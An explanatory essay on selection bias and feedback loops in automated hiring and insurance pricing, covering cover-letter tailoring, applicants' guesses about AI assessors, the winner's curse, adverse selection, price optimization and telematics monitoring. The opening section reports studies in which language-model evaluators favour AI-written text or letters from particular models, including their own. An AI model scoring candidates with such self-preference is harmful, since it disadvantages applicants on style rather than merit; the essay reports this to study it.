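Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut its bias from 82% to 61%. A majority vote among GPT-4o and two very small models cut the bias to 30%. But the two small models can outvote GPT-4o, so part of that improvement may come from more random choices, which would also make the group worse at recognizing good resumes.

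A follow-up with newer models suggests a smaller problem. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates out of ten. The test included no letters written by people, so it isn't a direct replication.

When the scoring models were given only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. When the scoring models were also given the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own almost no extra points.

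To test how much the choice of model could affect an applicant, Pagan and colleagues gave the stronger half of each pool letters from one model and the weaker half letters from another. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell out of the top half. The worst combination of models pushed out another 1.8, so the choice of model displaced roughly as many stronger candidates as ordinary variation in the scores did. The candidates had not actually applied for these jobs, and no recruiter judged them.

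Measurable features of style, especially how closely a letter matched the job advert, explained almost all of the differences between writers. Xu and colleagues had suggested that models recognize their own text, but a shared preference for certain styles may be enough to explain the results. Applicants who can't pay for a good model would still be disadvantaged, much like those who paid $40 a point, although many will use a free chatbot rather than a model on their own laptop.

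Both studies tested models at a single point in time. Xu and colleagues suggest that a dominant model's style could become entrenched among applicants over repeated hiring rounds. A ranker trained on another language model's grades, like the one at Indeed, could also learn that model's bias toward certain writing styles. Neither study tested either possibility.

### When every cover letter fits the job

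An old explanation from economists is that employers read cover letters because tailoring one takes time. If better workers find this easier, an employer can learn something about an applicant from a tailored letter, regardless of its content. A tool that makes tailoring effortless removes this signal.

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that writes the letter for them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs there before and after language models spread. Before, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Freelancers who sent more tailored letters also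 tended to spend longer on the application and were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the work.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5.8 million applications on the same site for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and the freelancers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer disappeared.

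The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply fell by 70% for letters written with the tool, and by 36% for letters from freelancers who didn't use it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they seem to have trusted all tailored letters less. Some of the letters written without it may have come from ChatGPT, though, which Cui and colleagues couldn't observe. A screening model trained on applications from before the launch would have kept rewarding tailoring until someone retrained it.

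Employers instead relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which summarize past work on the site. The link between these scores and replies strengthened by 22%. This shift may favour established freelancers, since newcomers have little reputation and can build one only if somebody hires them. The shift also makes selective labels a bigger problem.

It is less clear whether employers ended up hiring less able workers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from application letters and everything else stays as it was before language models. They estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and that average wages would fall by 5%. Pagan and colleagues cite the simulated 19% drop as an observed effect of AI. Cui and colleagues found no changes in hiring, wages or job completion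 in the months after the launch, though they warn that this may not hold in the long run.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found in experiments on hiring and start-up investing that giving applicants ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate. But it made evaluators more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, plausibly because poor English had been hiding those applicants' abilities. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an older kind of writing aid, which did not generate text, raised job seekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Software that writes the whole letter can remove evidence of the applicant's effort, whereas correcting grammar mostly removes noise.

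### Guessing what an AI wants

Applicants seldom know what a model scores highly, so they have to guess. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people tend to make similar guesses. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human to do it.

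In one of the studies, people who were asked to describe themselves without any mention of an assessment rated their analytical thinking at 5.42 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI, so expecting an AI raised it more than twice as much. If an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of participants would have been accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one. That figure probably overstates the effect, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next, and some would cross the cutoff even if the assessor stayed the same.

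Most participants came from an online research panel and were not looking for a job. Goergen and colleagues found a similar difference among 278 freelancers applying for real work on Upwork, but couldn't guarantee that the two groups were comparable. The effect also appeared when people ranked their own traits to win a place in a paid research pool. It shrank when people heard that a human would make the final decision, and reversed when Goergen and colleagues told them it was a mistake to think an algorithm ignores emotions and intuition and asked them to write down why it might consider these qualities.

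Nobody had told these people what the assessor rewarded, so they were responding to what they believed about AI. An employer could therefore change its data just by announcing that it uses AI. If it later told applicants what the model scores highly, their answers could change again.

Other applicants respond to specific tips. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of interviews that applicants record for an AI to assess, nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users said they deliberately used certain keywords.

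Some applicants abandon their applications. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to a recorded interview assessed by AI, a live online interview or no interview. Requiring the recorded interview cut the share who continued with their application by about 53% and mainly put off women and the best-qualified applicants. Those who left may have disliked talking to a camera more than being assessed by AI. Either way, a model trained on the interview results would learn from a weaker pool of applicants.

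### Is the skill worth learning?

Models of gaming assume that applicants can change their files but not their abilities. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published a model with the opposite assumption, in which workers can improve their test results only by becoming skilled. A worker trains if

wage × (chance of getting the job if skilled − chance if unskilled) > cost of training

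The employer sees only the result of an imperfect test. It sets the result it requires from each group of workers based on how many workers in that group it believes are skilled.

Suppose groups A and B have identical abilities and training costs. In each group, training costs less than $5,000 for 20% of people and less than $8,000 for 60%. Getting the job is worth $10,000. Half of skilled workers clearly pass the employer's test, and half get an unclear result. Of unskilled workers, 20% get an unclear result and the rest fail. The employer hires everyone who clearly passes, and hires people with an unclear result if they are more likely than not to be skilled.

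| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer believes to be skilled | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that someone with an unclear result is skilled | 79% | 38% |
| Does the employer hire people with unclear results? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a job if skilled | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of a job if unskilled | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Share who train | 60% | 20% |

The employer's beliefs about both groups are correct, but only because it acts on them. Retraining the screening software would leave both rules unchanged. More interviews would only confirm that 20% of group B are skilled, whereas in the earlier example they could have corrected an employer's wrong estimate from ten interviews. For more of group B to become skilled, the employer would have to relax its rule for B, and people in B would have to hear about it in time to train.

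*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020), by Lydia Liu and colleagues, extends this model to scores built from many features and to groups whose features differ. It assumes people decide whether to train based on how the current rule treats their group. Microsoft Research illustrates the paper with a university that admits students by their scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. A cutoff of 1400 discourages students in the lower-scoring group from preparing, so fewer qualified students score between 1200 and 1500 the next year. The university responds by raising its cutoff to 1500, which discourages the lower-scoring group further. If no single rule works best for every group, every stable outcome in this model leaves some group with fewer qualified people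 than another.

Using a separate rule for each group can help, but if every possible rule makes some errors, it can also hurt a group that starts with few qualified people. The table gives an example in which the employer judges the groups separately. If it had to treat them alike and they were equally large, it would believe that 40% of all applicants were skilled. Someone with an unclear result would then have a 63% chance of being skilled, so the employer would hire such applicants from both groups, and the share of B who train would rise to 60%. But if A made up less than about 21% of applicants, the employer would become strict with everyone, and the share of A who train would fall to 20%.

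Liu and colleagues found that subsidizing training raises the share of qualified people in a disadvantaged group. In the example, a $3,000 subsidy for group B would make training worth $8,000 to its members even under the strict rule. Once 60% of them had trained, the employer would relax the rule, and the subsidy could end. But earlier research found that paying for exam coaching that raises scores but not ability could harm the group it was meant to help.

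An employer could also break the pattern by anticipating how workers will respond to its hiring rule. If it started hiring people from B with unclear test results, 62% of those hires would be unskilled at first, but more people in B would train once they trusted the new rule. Somerstep and colleagues compare an employer that looks ahead in this way, whose policy is performatively optimal, with one that only reacts to the current workforce. They prove that, under certain conditions on wages and profits in Coate and Loury's model, the employer that looks ahead has a more skilled workforce and earns at least as much. If its test is also nearly perfect, the groups end up almost equally skilled.

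Somerstep and colleagues simulated a more detailed labour market in which skill comes in degrees. Workers usually became more skilled when the employer looked ahead than when it only reacted, but they were worse off overall, and the gaps between groups were about as large.

More skill can leave workers worse off. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to a worker and training costs everyone $6,000. If trained people always pass the employer's test and untrained people pass half the time, training raises a worker's expected earnings by only $5,000, so nobody trains and the average worker gains $5,000. If the employer makes the test so strict that only trained people pass, everyone trains and gets the job, but each gains only $4,000 after paying for training.

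These results assume that workers know the employer's policy and that the employer knows how they will respond. They also assume that the employer, or the vendor that screens for it, is big enough to affect people's decisions about training. Somerstep and colleagues note that few studies have tested such models on real data, and one of their two examples is about admissions to Duke University. The field evidence on screening software covers what applicants write, how they describe themselves and whether they apply, but it doesn't yet show whether the software has led people to learn a skill or give up on learning one.

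## Which customers does an insurer learn from?

An employer never sees how the applicants it rejects would have performed. An insurer rejects fewer people, but most of those who get a quote buy elsewhere, and it never sees their claims. Suppose 1,000 drivers ask a car insurer for a quote. It declines 50, and 100 of the others buy. About 15 of the buyers make a claim in the first year. The insurer will price the next 1,000 drivers using the records of those 100 buyers.

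An insurer's pool of customers starts to narrow before anyone asks for a quote. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) points out that marketing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure) affect which customers pricing actuaries later analyse. An insurer that advertises mainly to homeowners, for instance, will have little data on drivers who rent.

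Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing teams, points out that an insurer setting a price needs the expected claims of everyone with a given set of rating factors, but its records cover only those who bought a policy. As with hiring records, the two averages differ if something missing from the file affects both who buys a policy and how much they claim. For example, a rival with telematics data might offer careful drivers a discount. Those drivers then leave the first insurer, which can't distinguish them from others with the same rating factors and so overestimates the average claims of the whole group.

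### The cheapest of five quotes

Selection can cost an insurer money even if drivers know nothing about their own risk. Suppose five insurers each estimate the yearly cost of a driver whose true expected cost is $500, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $50. An insurer with one year of records from 660 such drivers would have roughly that error if every claim cost $3,300, about the average at the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied.

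Each insurer quotes its own estimate, with nothing added for overheads or profit, and the driver takes the cheapest. The five quotes average $500. But the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the cheapest quote averages 500 − 1.163 × 50, or about $442, and the insurer that wins the customer loses about $58 on average.

Economists call this the winner's curse. The GIRO Working Party's *Winner’s Curse* (2009), by a group of UK actuaries, illustrates it with three people bidding for a picture worth £63 million. Each bids £62, £63 or £64 million at random. The winner pays £64 million in 70% of cases, and the average winning bid is £63.7 million. The loss grows with the number of bidders and with their uncertainty, and the same is true of the insurers:

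| Number of insurers quoting | Winner's average loss, errors of $50 | Winner's average loss, errors of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $28 | $56 |
| 5 | $58 | $116 |
| 10 | $77 | $154 |
| 20 | $93 | $187 |

Price comparison websites make more insurers compete for each customer. They handle about two thirds of new car insurance business in the UK, according to Burning Cost, which cites the country's financial regulator.

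Each insurer then refits its model on its own customers. The result depends on whether the insurers are wrong about whole groups or about individuals.

Suppose first that the insurers are wrong about a group, such as young drivers in one city, and that their estimates are $442, $475, $500, $525 and $558. The cheapest insurer gets all the customers, loses $58 on each and raises its estimate to $500. The next year, the insurer at $475 gets them all, loses $25 on each and also moves to $500, where the price then stays. The insurers at $525 and $558 have sold nothing, so they have no claims from which to learn that their estimates are too high. As in hiring, the pessimistic errors last. Real customers don't all choose the cheapest quote, so an expensive insurer would get a little data.

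Now suppose that each insurer makes a different error for each driver, because it has different data and a different model. Each wins about a fifth of the drivers, mostly those whose costs it has underestimated. Its estimates are right on average across everyone who asked for a quote, but its own customers cost an average of $58 more than they pay. If it raises every premium by $58, its quotes will be higher than the cost of the average driver who asks for one. But if all five insurers do this, the cheapest quote averages $500 and no insurer loses money. The bidders for the picture would each have to lower their bids by £0.7 million for the same reason.

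If only one insurer makes this correction, it wins about 3.5% of drivers instead of 20%. It still loses about $35 on each, because it now wins only drivers whose costs it has badly underestimated. Its total loss falls by about 90%, but its sales also fall by more than 80%.

Burning Cost warns that an insurer may mistake its own customers' claims for confirmation that its model works. In these examples, the accounts would show the loss within a year. A loss of $58 could go unnoticed for longer if premiums included more for overheads and profit, or if claims took years to settle. According to the blog, there is no known published estimate of the size of the resulting bias in UK home or car insurance.

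### When does a market unravel?

Customers sometimes know more about their own risk than the insurer does. This can lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because of the price and high-risk ones stay. The earlier retraining example assumed that average claims rise by 30 cents for each extra dollar of premium. A simple model shows how adverse selection could cause such a rise.

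Suppose a group of drivers have identical files, but their expected claims range evenly from $200 to $800, and each driver knows their own figure. Each will pay that amount plus $100 for the security of being insured. The insurer starts at $500, the average for the whole group. Drivers who expect to claim less than $400 leave, and the rest cost $600 on average. When the insurer raises the premium to $600, those below $500 leave, and the average rises to $650. The premium keeps rising towards $700, where only a third of the drivers are left. The outcome depends on how much extra the drivers will pay:

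| Extra that drivers will pay for security | Stable premium | Share of drivers who buy |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $800 | Practically none |
| $100 | $700 | One third |
| $200 | $600 | Two thirds |
| $300 | $500 | All |

While drivers are leaving, each extra dollar of premium raises the average claims of those who stay by 50 cents. Retraining therefore settles in every row, but in the first row almost no customers are left when it does. Economists call this unraveling. The risk is greatest when customers differ a lot in ways the insurer can't see and will pay little more than their expected claims.

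Compulsory insurance limits the damage because drivers who need liability cover can't all leave the market. They can still switch insurers, so a single insurer can lose its low-risk customers even if the market as a whole survives.

### Two claims in three years

Insurers also lose data by refusing customers. *Behavioral Professionals* (Rubinstein, 2023) studied a large Israeli insurer of trucks and other commercial vehicles. Between 2013 and 2020, the insurer sold about 175,000 policies to more than 13,000 customers. Its analysts graded each policy a month or two before it expired. "Go" meant they recommended renewing it at the same rate and terms. For almost half of the policies graded "No-Go", they recommended refusing comprehensive cover instead of charging more for it.

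The grades depended heavily on recent claims. But once Rubinstein accounted for a customer's whole claims history, recent claims added almost nothing to predictions of cost. The insurer overreacted to bad luck when it decided whom to cover. It also gave too little weight to lasting differences when it set premiums, which barely changed with a vehicle's age or a customer's long-run record, although both predicted costs.

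Israeli law let the insurer charge any price for this kind of cover. In theory, refusing someone at every price makes sense only if adverse selection is severe. Rubinstein estimated that customers knew only a little more about their risk than the insurer did, and that refusing them lowered its profits. These estimates rely on a model of how customers choose insurers, but the weak link between recent claims and later costs was measured more directly from the records.

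Other insurers in the market behaved similarly. Rubinstein sent them invented applications through an insurance agency and couldn't get a quote for any new customer with two or more claims in the previous three years. A truck that averages one claim every five years has a 12% chance of at least two in any three-year period. The owner of a single truck could therefore lose access to new cover by chance alone. Large fleets faced less of this risk because good and bad luck average out across many vehicles.

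The grades came from analysts rather than a trained model, but refusing a customer removes data whether a person or a model makes the decision. Rubinstein could test the insurer's judgement only because the insurer had kept some customers with recent claims.

New customers also cost the insurer more than expected from their files, which fits both adverse selection and the winner's curse. Existing customers rarely looked at competitors' prices unless their own went up, so the insurer could keep making mistakes without losing these customers. The insurer's managers had hardly changed premiums in earlier years, but they raised them moderately after Rubinstein told them that they seemed to be mispricing vehicles by age.

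### Equal prices at each insurer, unequal prices overall

If each insurer sees a different slice of the market, a fairness test on its own customers can be misleading. One such test is demographic parity, which in its simplest form requires two groups to pay the same average premium. Suppose that two insurers each charge all their customers the same price, but attract different people:

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Average across the market |
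|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 customers at $400 | 20 customers at $600 | $440 |
| Group B | 20 customers at $400 | 80 customers at $600 | $560 |

Both insurers pass the test, yet people in group B pay $120 more on average than people in group A. To close the gap, each insurer could charge A $60 more and B $60 less. Both groups would then average $500 across the market, but each insurer would fail the test on its own customers because it would charge A $120 more than B. Insurer 2 would also lose revenue, since most of its customers belong to B.

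Charpentier, Côté and colleagues (2024) raised this conflict with Ontario's insurance regulator in *Feedback on FSRA’s “Proposed Automobile Insurance Rating and Underwriting Supervision Guidance”*. They cited a preprint in which Marie-Pier Côté, Olivier Côté and Arthur Charpentier found that parity within one insurer's portfolio often conflicts with parity across the market. They asked the regulator to specify which population it means, such as one insurer's clients or everyone in the province with a certain kind of cover. In a numerical example in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026), changing the reference population changes which group targets satisfy the paper's balance condition, even though the insurer's customers and price classes stay the same.

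The three researchers studied whether an insurer can work out market-wide fair premiums from its own records. Their July 2026 paper, *Recoverability of market-wide fair insurance premiums under selection bias*, is listed in the SCOR Foundation's *Fairness of predictive models*. In statistics, a quantity is recoverable if one can calculate it from the selected records, stated assumptions and any outside data. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) treats recoverability as something to establish before choosing an estimation method, since no method can make up for information that the records lack.

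Suppose drivers in group B fall into two classes, which cost $400 and $600 to insure. The cheaper class makes up 80% of an insurer's customers from B but only 50% of B in the whole market. The insurer must charge its own customers from B an average of $440 to cover their costs. If it reweights the two classes to match the market, it gets the correct market average of $500. This works only if the insurer knows each class's market share and has customers from both classes who are typical of their class. If a rival has attracted the careful drivers in a class, reweighting by class won't correct the error.

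Market shares by group are often hard to get. Charpentier and colleagues note that most insurance datasets include minority status only as census figures for an area, and that no insurer has the full distribution of protected characteristics across the market.

### What renewals teach an insurer about loyalty

Renewal data, like claims data, depend on past prices. An insurer records who renews at which price, and price optimization uses these records to vary premiums by how likely each customer is to accept them, separately from the customer's risk. The training label is whether the customer renewed, so renewals at this year's prices become training data for next year's prices.

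Suppose an insurer has 1,600 customers who each cost it $400 a year and pay a $400 premium. The insurer raises the premium by 10% every year. Half of the customers never compare prices. The other half do, and after each increase, half of those still with the insurer leave.

| Year | Renewal premium | Customers offered renewal | Customers who renew | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $440 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 75% |
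| 2 | $484 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 3 | $532 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 4 | $586 | 900 | 850 | 94% |

The renewal rate climbs although nobody has become less sensitive to price, because earlier increases drove out most of the customers who wouldn't accept them. A model that includes how long someone has been a customer would correctly predict that the remaining long-standing customers accept increases. If the insurer uses the model to set prices, these customers will pay still more. By the fourth year they already pay 46% more than they cost the insurer.

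The two kinds of data also affect each other. High-risk drivers may renew at a high price because no other insurer offers them a better one. Burning Cost points out that price and risk can therefore be linked among the customers who renew, even if the insurer's price increases had nothing to do with risk.

Since January 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred home and car insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than an equivalent new customer would pay. Under this rule, the insurer in the example could keep its renewal premium at $586 only by quoting $586 to new customers too, and it would sell few policies on a comparison site at that price. The rule also makes it harder to fund discounts for new customers by overcharging loyal ones, so people who switch every year may end up paying more. The FCA published an evaluation of the rule in July 2025. The gap between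 what new and long-standing customers pay is a better measure of whether such a rule works than average premiums alone, which also change with the cost of repairs.

US states have mostly relied on older laws against unfair discrimination. California told insurers in February 2015 that price optimization was illegal. In an example from Insurance Journal (2015), an insurer charges one of two equally risky customers more because people where she lives are less likely to shop around. By that November, Colorado had become the 15th jurisdiction to take the same position as California, according to a later report in Insurance Journal (2015).

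Texas followed in September 2026 with a bulletin, which the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) presents as a reminder of existing law. The department cites charging long-term customers more because they are less likely to shop around as an example of an illegal practice. AAIS's *Texas Adopts 28 TAC §5.9503 and §5.9504* (2026) describes separate rules, adopted in January 2026, that require insurers to explain refusals to customers and report the reasons to the state by ZIP code.

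*Texas price optimization is unfairly discriminatory* (Sugrim, 2026) reports that the bulletin acknowledges price optimization has no universally accepted definition. The bulletin treats any difference in premium between two customers with the same risk profile as unfairly discriminatory. A state announcement in the Waco Tribune-Herald is slightly more permissive, because it objects only to factors related to neither risk nor the company's expenses. The difference could matter to an insurer that charges less online because selling there is cheaper.

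Insurers have defended their use of consumer data by saying that they rate groups of customers, not individuals, and that this keeps prices relatively stable, according to Insurance Business' *Insurer’s ‘price optimization’ under scrutiny*. In United Policyholders' *Price optimization allegations challenged NAIC investigating practice*, the insurer Allstate calls a consumer group's allegations inaccurate. The argument about groups doesn't answer the main complaint, because an insurer can overcharge a whole group of loyal customers as easily as one, and California's definition explicitly covers the willingness to pay of a "class of individuals". The stability argument is better where an insurer spreads a steep increase over several years, but the insurer could do that for all customers, whether or not they shop around.

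The Consumer Federation of America argues that price optimization is worse in insurance than in other markets because most drivers must have car insurance and people with a mortgage must insure their homes. In *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization*, it adds that the practice raises prices for people who lack the time or means to shop around. Consumer Reports' *CR letter calling on state insurance commissioners to condemn “price optimization”* cites an Allstate plan in Maryland to vary price increases by customers' willingness to pay.

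*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) finds that whether a ban leaves customers better off as a whole depends on the market. The paper also finds that charging two groups the same price can widen the gap between their markups, where a markup is what a customer pays minus what that customer costs the insurer. If customers in one group cost $400 each and those in the other cost $500, a common price of $450 closes the price gap, but the insurer makes $50 on each customer in the first group and loses $50 on each in the second.

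### How can an insurer fill the gaps?

The most direct remedy is to vary prices at random. Suppose an insurer offers 1,000 people a premium of $500 and another 1,000 a premium of $550. At $500, 600 people buy, and they cost $480 each. At $550, 500 people buy, and they cost $500 each. If the price doesn't change how people drive or what they report, the 100 people whom the extra $50 drove away cost $380 each:

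(600 × $480 − 500 × $500) / 100 = $380

The average cost of customers who would switch is well below the average for either set of buyers, and it is the figure that matters for a price change. LSE Business Review makes this point about standard tests for adverse selection, which average these customers together with people who would never switch.

A real test would have to be far bigger to measure the difference in claims. With claims of $3,300 each, a single driver's yearly cost has a standard deviation of about $1,285, because most drivers cost nothing and a few cost thousands. The average for 500 buyers has a standard error of about $57, so the $20 difference in claims could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to $5 would take about 66,000 buyers at each price. But 1,000 quotes at each price are enough to show that fewer people buy at $550. An insurer therefore learns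 what customers will pay much faster than it learns what they cost, and it can use the same test for price optimization.

Read literally, the Texas bulletin would also forbid these tests, since they charge different premiums to people with the same risk. Burning Cost suggests that insurers instead use price changes they already make. When an insurer changes all its prices at a quarterly review, customers just before and just after the change pay different amounts for reasons unrelated to their own risk, so the insurer can compare the two groups. The comparison fails if the insurer changed its prices because it expected claims to change.

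Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new pricing rule would do from data gathered under an old one. Suppose the old rule randomly gave 80% of people a quote of $500 and 20% a quote of $550. The insurer now wants to charge $550 in cities and $500 elsewhere. It keeps only the past quotes that match the new rule and divides each result by the probability of that quote:

estimated profit per quote = (1/n) × sum over matching quotes of (profit / probability of the quoted price)

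Here n is the number of all past quotes, and a quote that led to no sale has a profit of zero. Each city quote at $550 counts five times, and each quote at $500 elsewhere counts 1.25 times. Suppose there were 10,000 quotes, half of them in cities. The 1,000 city quotes at $550 made $25 each on average, and the 4,000 quotes at $500 elsewhere made $12 each on average. The estimate is (5 × $25,000 + 1.25 × $48,000) / 10,000, or $18.50 per quote.

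The method can't evaluate a premium of $600, because the insurer never offered it under the old rule. For the same reason, it can't evaluate changes to a deterministic rule. It also assumes that rivals' prices stay the same, which is doubtful in a market where most buyers compare quotes.

The weighting that Li and colleagues used for applicants who never got an interview can also correct a claims model for people who didn't buy. Burning Cost prefers a doubly robust version, which first predicts claims for everyone who got a quote, then corrects those predictions using the weighted errors for actual buyers. It gives the right average if either the claims model or the model of who buys is correct. Both versions fail if hidden characteristics affect both purchases and claims. Their estimates also become erratic when few people buy, because at a purchase rate of 2% each buyer stands for 50 people.

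Insurers need records of unsuccessful quotes for any of this. Burning Cost says insurers often delete them after six to twelve months, although claims can take three to five years to develop fully.

If the five insurers in the earlier example pooled their claims records in a shared database, each would have data on 3,300 drivers instead of 660, and the standard error would fall from $50 to about $22. They would also base their quotes on the same estimate, so the cheapest quote would no longer come from whichever insurer had made the largest underestimate. All five would share any remaining error, as employers do when they use the same screening model. An insurer whose high quotes had driven away a group of drivers could also see what those drivers cost its rivals.

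Even a pooled database has no claims from people whom every insurer refused. The reports that Texas now requires will give regulators the reasons for such refusals, but they can't show whether those people's claims would have exceeded their premiums.

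## Does a premium change people's risk, or only the record of it?

The claims an insurer sees depend partly on its prices. After a surcharge, a driver might slow down, pay for his next dent himself or drop his insurance. An insurer that looks only at its own claims would see fewer of them in all three cases.

### Six months with a device in the car

Jin and Vasserman looked for real changes in driving at an insurer that invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, and drivers got feedback as they drove, including beeps. Customers knew what the device tracked but not how the insurer would turn it into a price. Volunteers got an average of 4.6% off their first premium, however they drove. At renewal, depending on their score, they got a further discount, typically around 7%, or occasionally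 a surcharge, and this adjustment carried over to later renewals.

Jin and Vasserman had records of more than a million drivers in 22 states, but no claims from before those drivers joined the insurer. So they compared volunteers' claims during monitoring with their claims over the following year. They used customers without a device as a control group to account for changes that affected all drivers. The table gives claims per 1,000 drivers per six months, not adjusted for differences between the groups.

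| | First six months | Following year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored at first | 32 | 39 | +7 |
| Never monitored | 45 | 44 | −1 |

After the devices were removed, the volunteers' claims rose by 8 per 1,000 relative to the other group's. Adjusted for characteristics such as age, car and driving record, the increase was 9 per 1,000, meaning that volunteers made 23% fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. But the device was in use for only 142 days on average, or 78% of the period, so the estimated effect of a full six months of monitoring is about 30% (23% divided by 0.78). The revised version of Jin and Vasserman's paper keeps this estimate.

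In later periods, when nobody had a device, the two groups' claims moved in parallel. This makes it less likely that the volunteers' claims would have followed a different trend without the device, but some people may still have volunteered because they expected to drive little for the next few months. Mileage also counted against drivers, so part of the fall in claims may come from driving less, which prevents accidents without making each mile safer. Jin and Vasserman couldn't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched.

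The 30% also applies only to people who chose monitoring and completed it. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman counted these people as unmonitored, and the dropouts' claims were only 4% below those of customers who had never started. People who knew they couldn't or wouldn't change how they drove had little reason to take part, so compulsory monitoring would probably have a smaller average effect.

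### Safer drivers, or drivers on their best behaviour?

During the first six months, volunteers made 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than similar customers without a device. The change in behaviour explains 9 of the 14, or 64%. Jin and Vasserman attribute the rest to safer drivers being more likely to volunteer. Economists call this advantageous selection, the reverse of adverse selection.

The scores still predicted claims after monitoring ended. In the next six months, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers made 60% fewer claims than unmonitored customers, and the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Even among drivers with the same rating factors, a score one standard deviation worse than average was associated with 29% more claims, and taking past claims into account barely changed this figure. The average customer makes one liability claim in ten years, so an insurer can learn much more about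 a driver from six months of braking and speeding data than from six months without a claim.

An insurer could still set premiums too low by treating monitored claims as normal. At about $3,300 per claim, volunteers cost $106 each while monitored (0.032 × $3,300) and $129 each per six months afterwards. If the insurer had based their renewal premiums on the first figure, it would have lost $23 per customer in every later period. An actuary who retrained a model on all the claims without marking which came from monitored months would also underprice everyone who resembles a volunteer, though by less.

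The insurer avoided this by judging scores against the claims that drivers made after returning their devices. This works as long as the incentives stay the same. Suppose the insurer doubles the largest discount, and some risky drivers respond by driving gently for six months, then return to their old habits. Drivers with good scores would now include some who were careful only temporarily, so the group would make more claims than before. The insurer wouldn't find out until some time after those drivers had returned their devices. Jin and Vasserman saw no systematic difference in how much various kinds of drivers improved, but they observed only one type of programme.

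If drivers had learned lasting habits from the device, their later claims would have stayed low, and the comparison would have missed that part of the benefit. Jin and Vasserman tested for learning using drivers' earlier speeding violations and found no clear sign of it. Their results suggest that most drivers improved while doing so could lower their premiums. With permanent monitoring, the insurer would score drivers for as long as it insured them, but a six-month programme can't show whether people would keep up the effort for years.

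Monitoring drivers without their knowledge would instead record how they normally drive, because they would have no reason to change. In *Every day, data collectors learn more about us than we suspect*, Ross retells a New York Times report that General Motors and other carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. A Seattle man whose premium had jumped by 21% discovered that the data broker LexisNexis held a 258-page report on his driving. His case doesn't show how much of the increase came from the report. But the monitoring can't have made him drive more safely, since he didn't know about it. If enough drivers now assume that their cars report on them, newer data may reflect more careful driving than the data insurers used to build their models.

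### The $93 cost of being watched

Only about 15% of eligible customers accepted monitoring in the three states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely. To explain why, they built a model of how customers choose an insurer and a level of cover, and decide whether to be monitored. They estimate that the average customer would need to expect a gain of $93, about 12% of a year's liability premium, before agreeing.

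The discounts rarely came to that much. On the average liability premium of $380 for six months, 4.6% off the first period is $17 and 7% off the next is $27, or $44 in the first year. The $93 covers whatever else held people back, such as privacy concerns, the effort of driving carefully, or a mistaken belief about how they would score. Jin and Vasserman can't separate these reasons. Their model also assumes that customers look only one year ahead. If people count the discounts in later years and still refuse, they must dislike monitoring more than estimated.

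The model can also simulate a market without the programme. Compared with that market, monitoring made the average driver $11.60 a year better off, counting both those who took part and those who didn't. The insurer gained $7.90 per driver and its rivals lost $6.20, because it won some of their safer customers. The total gain is therefore $13.30 per driver. If monitoring had revealed who was safe but changed nobody's driving, the gain would have been only $4.80, so safer driving accounts for 64% of it. (This has no connection with the other 64%, the share of the gap in claims that comes from behaviour.)

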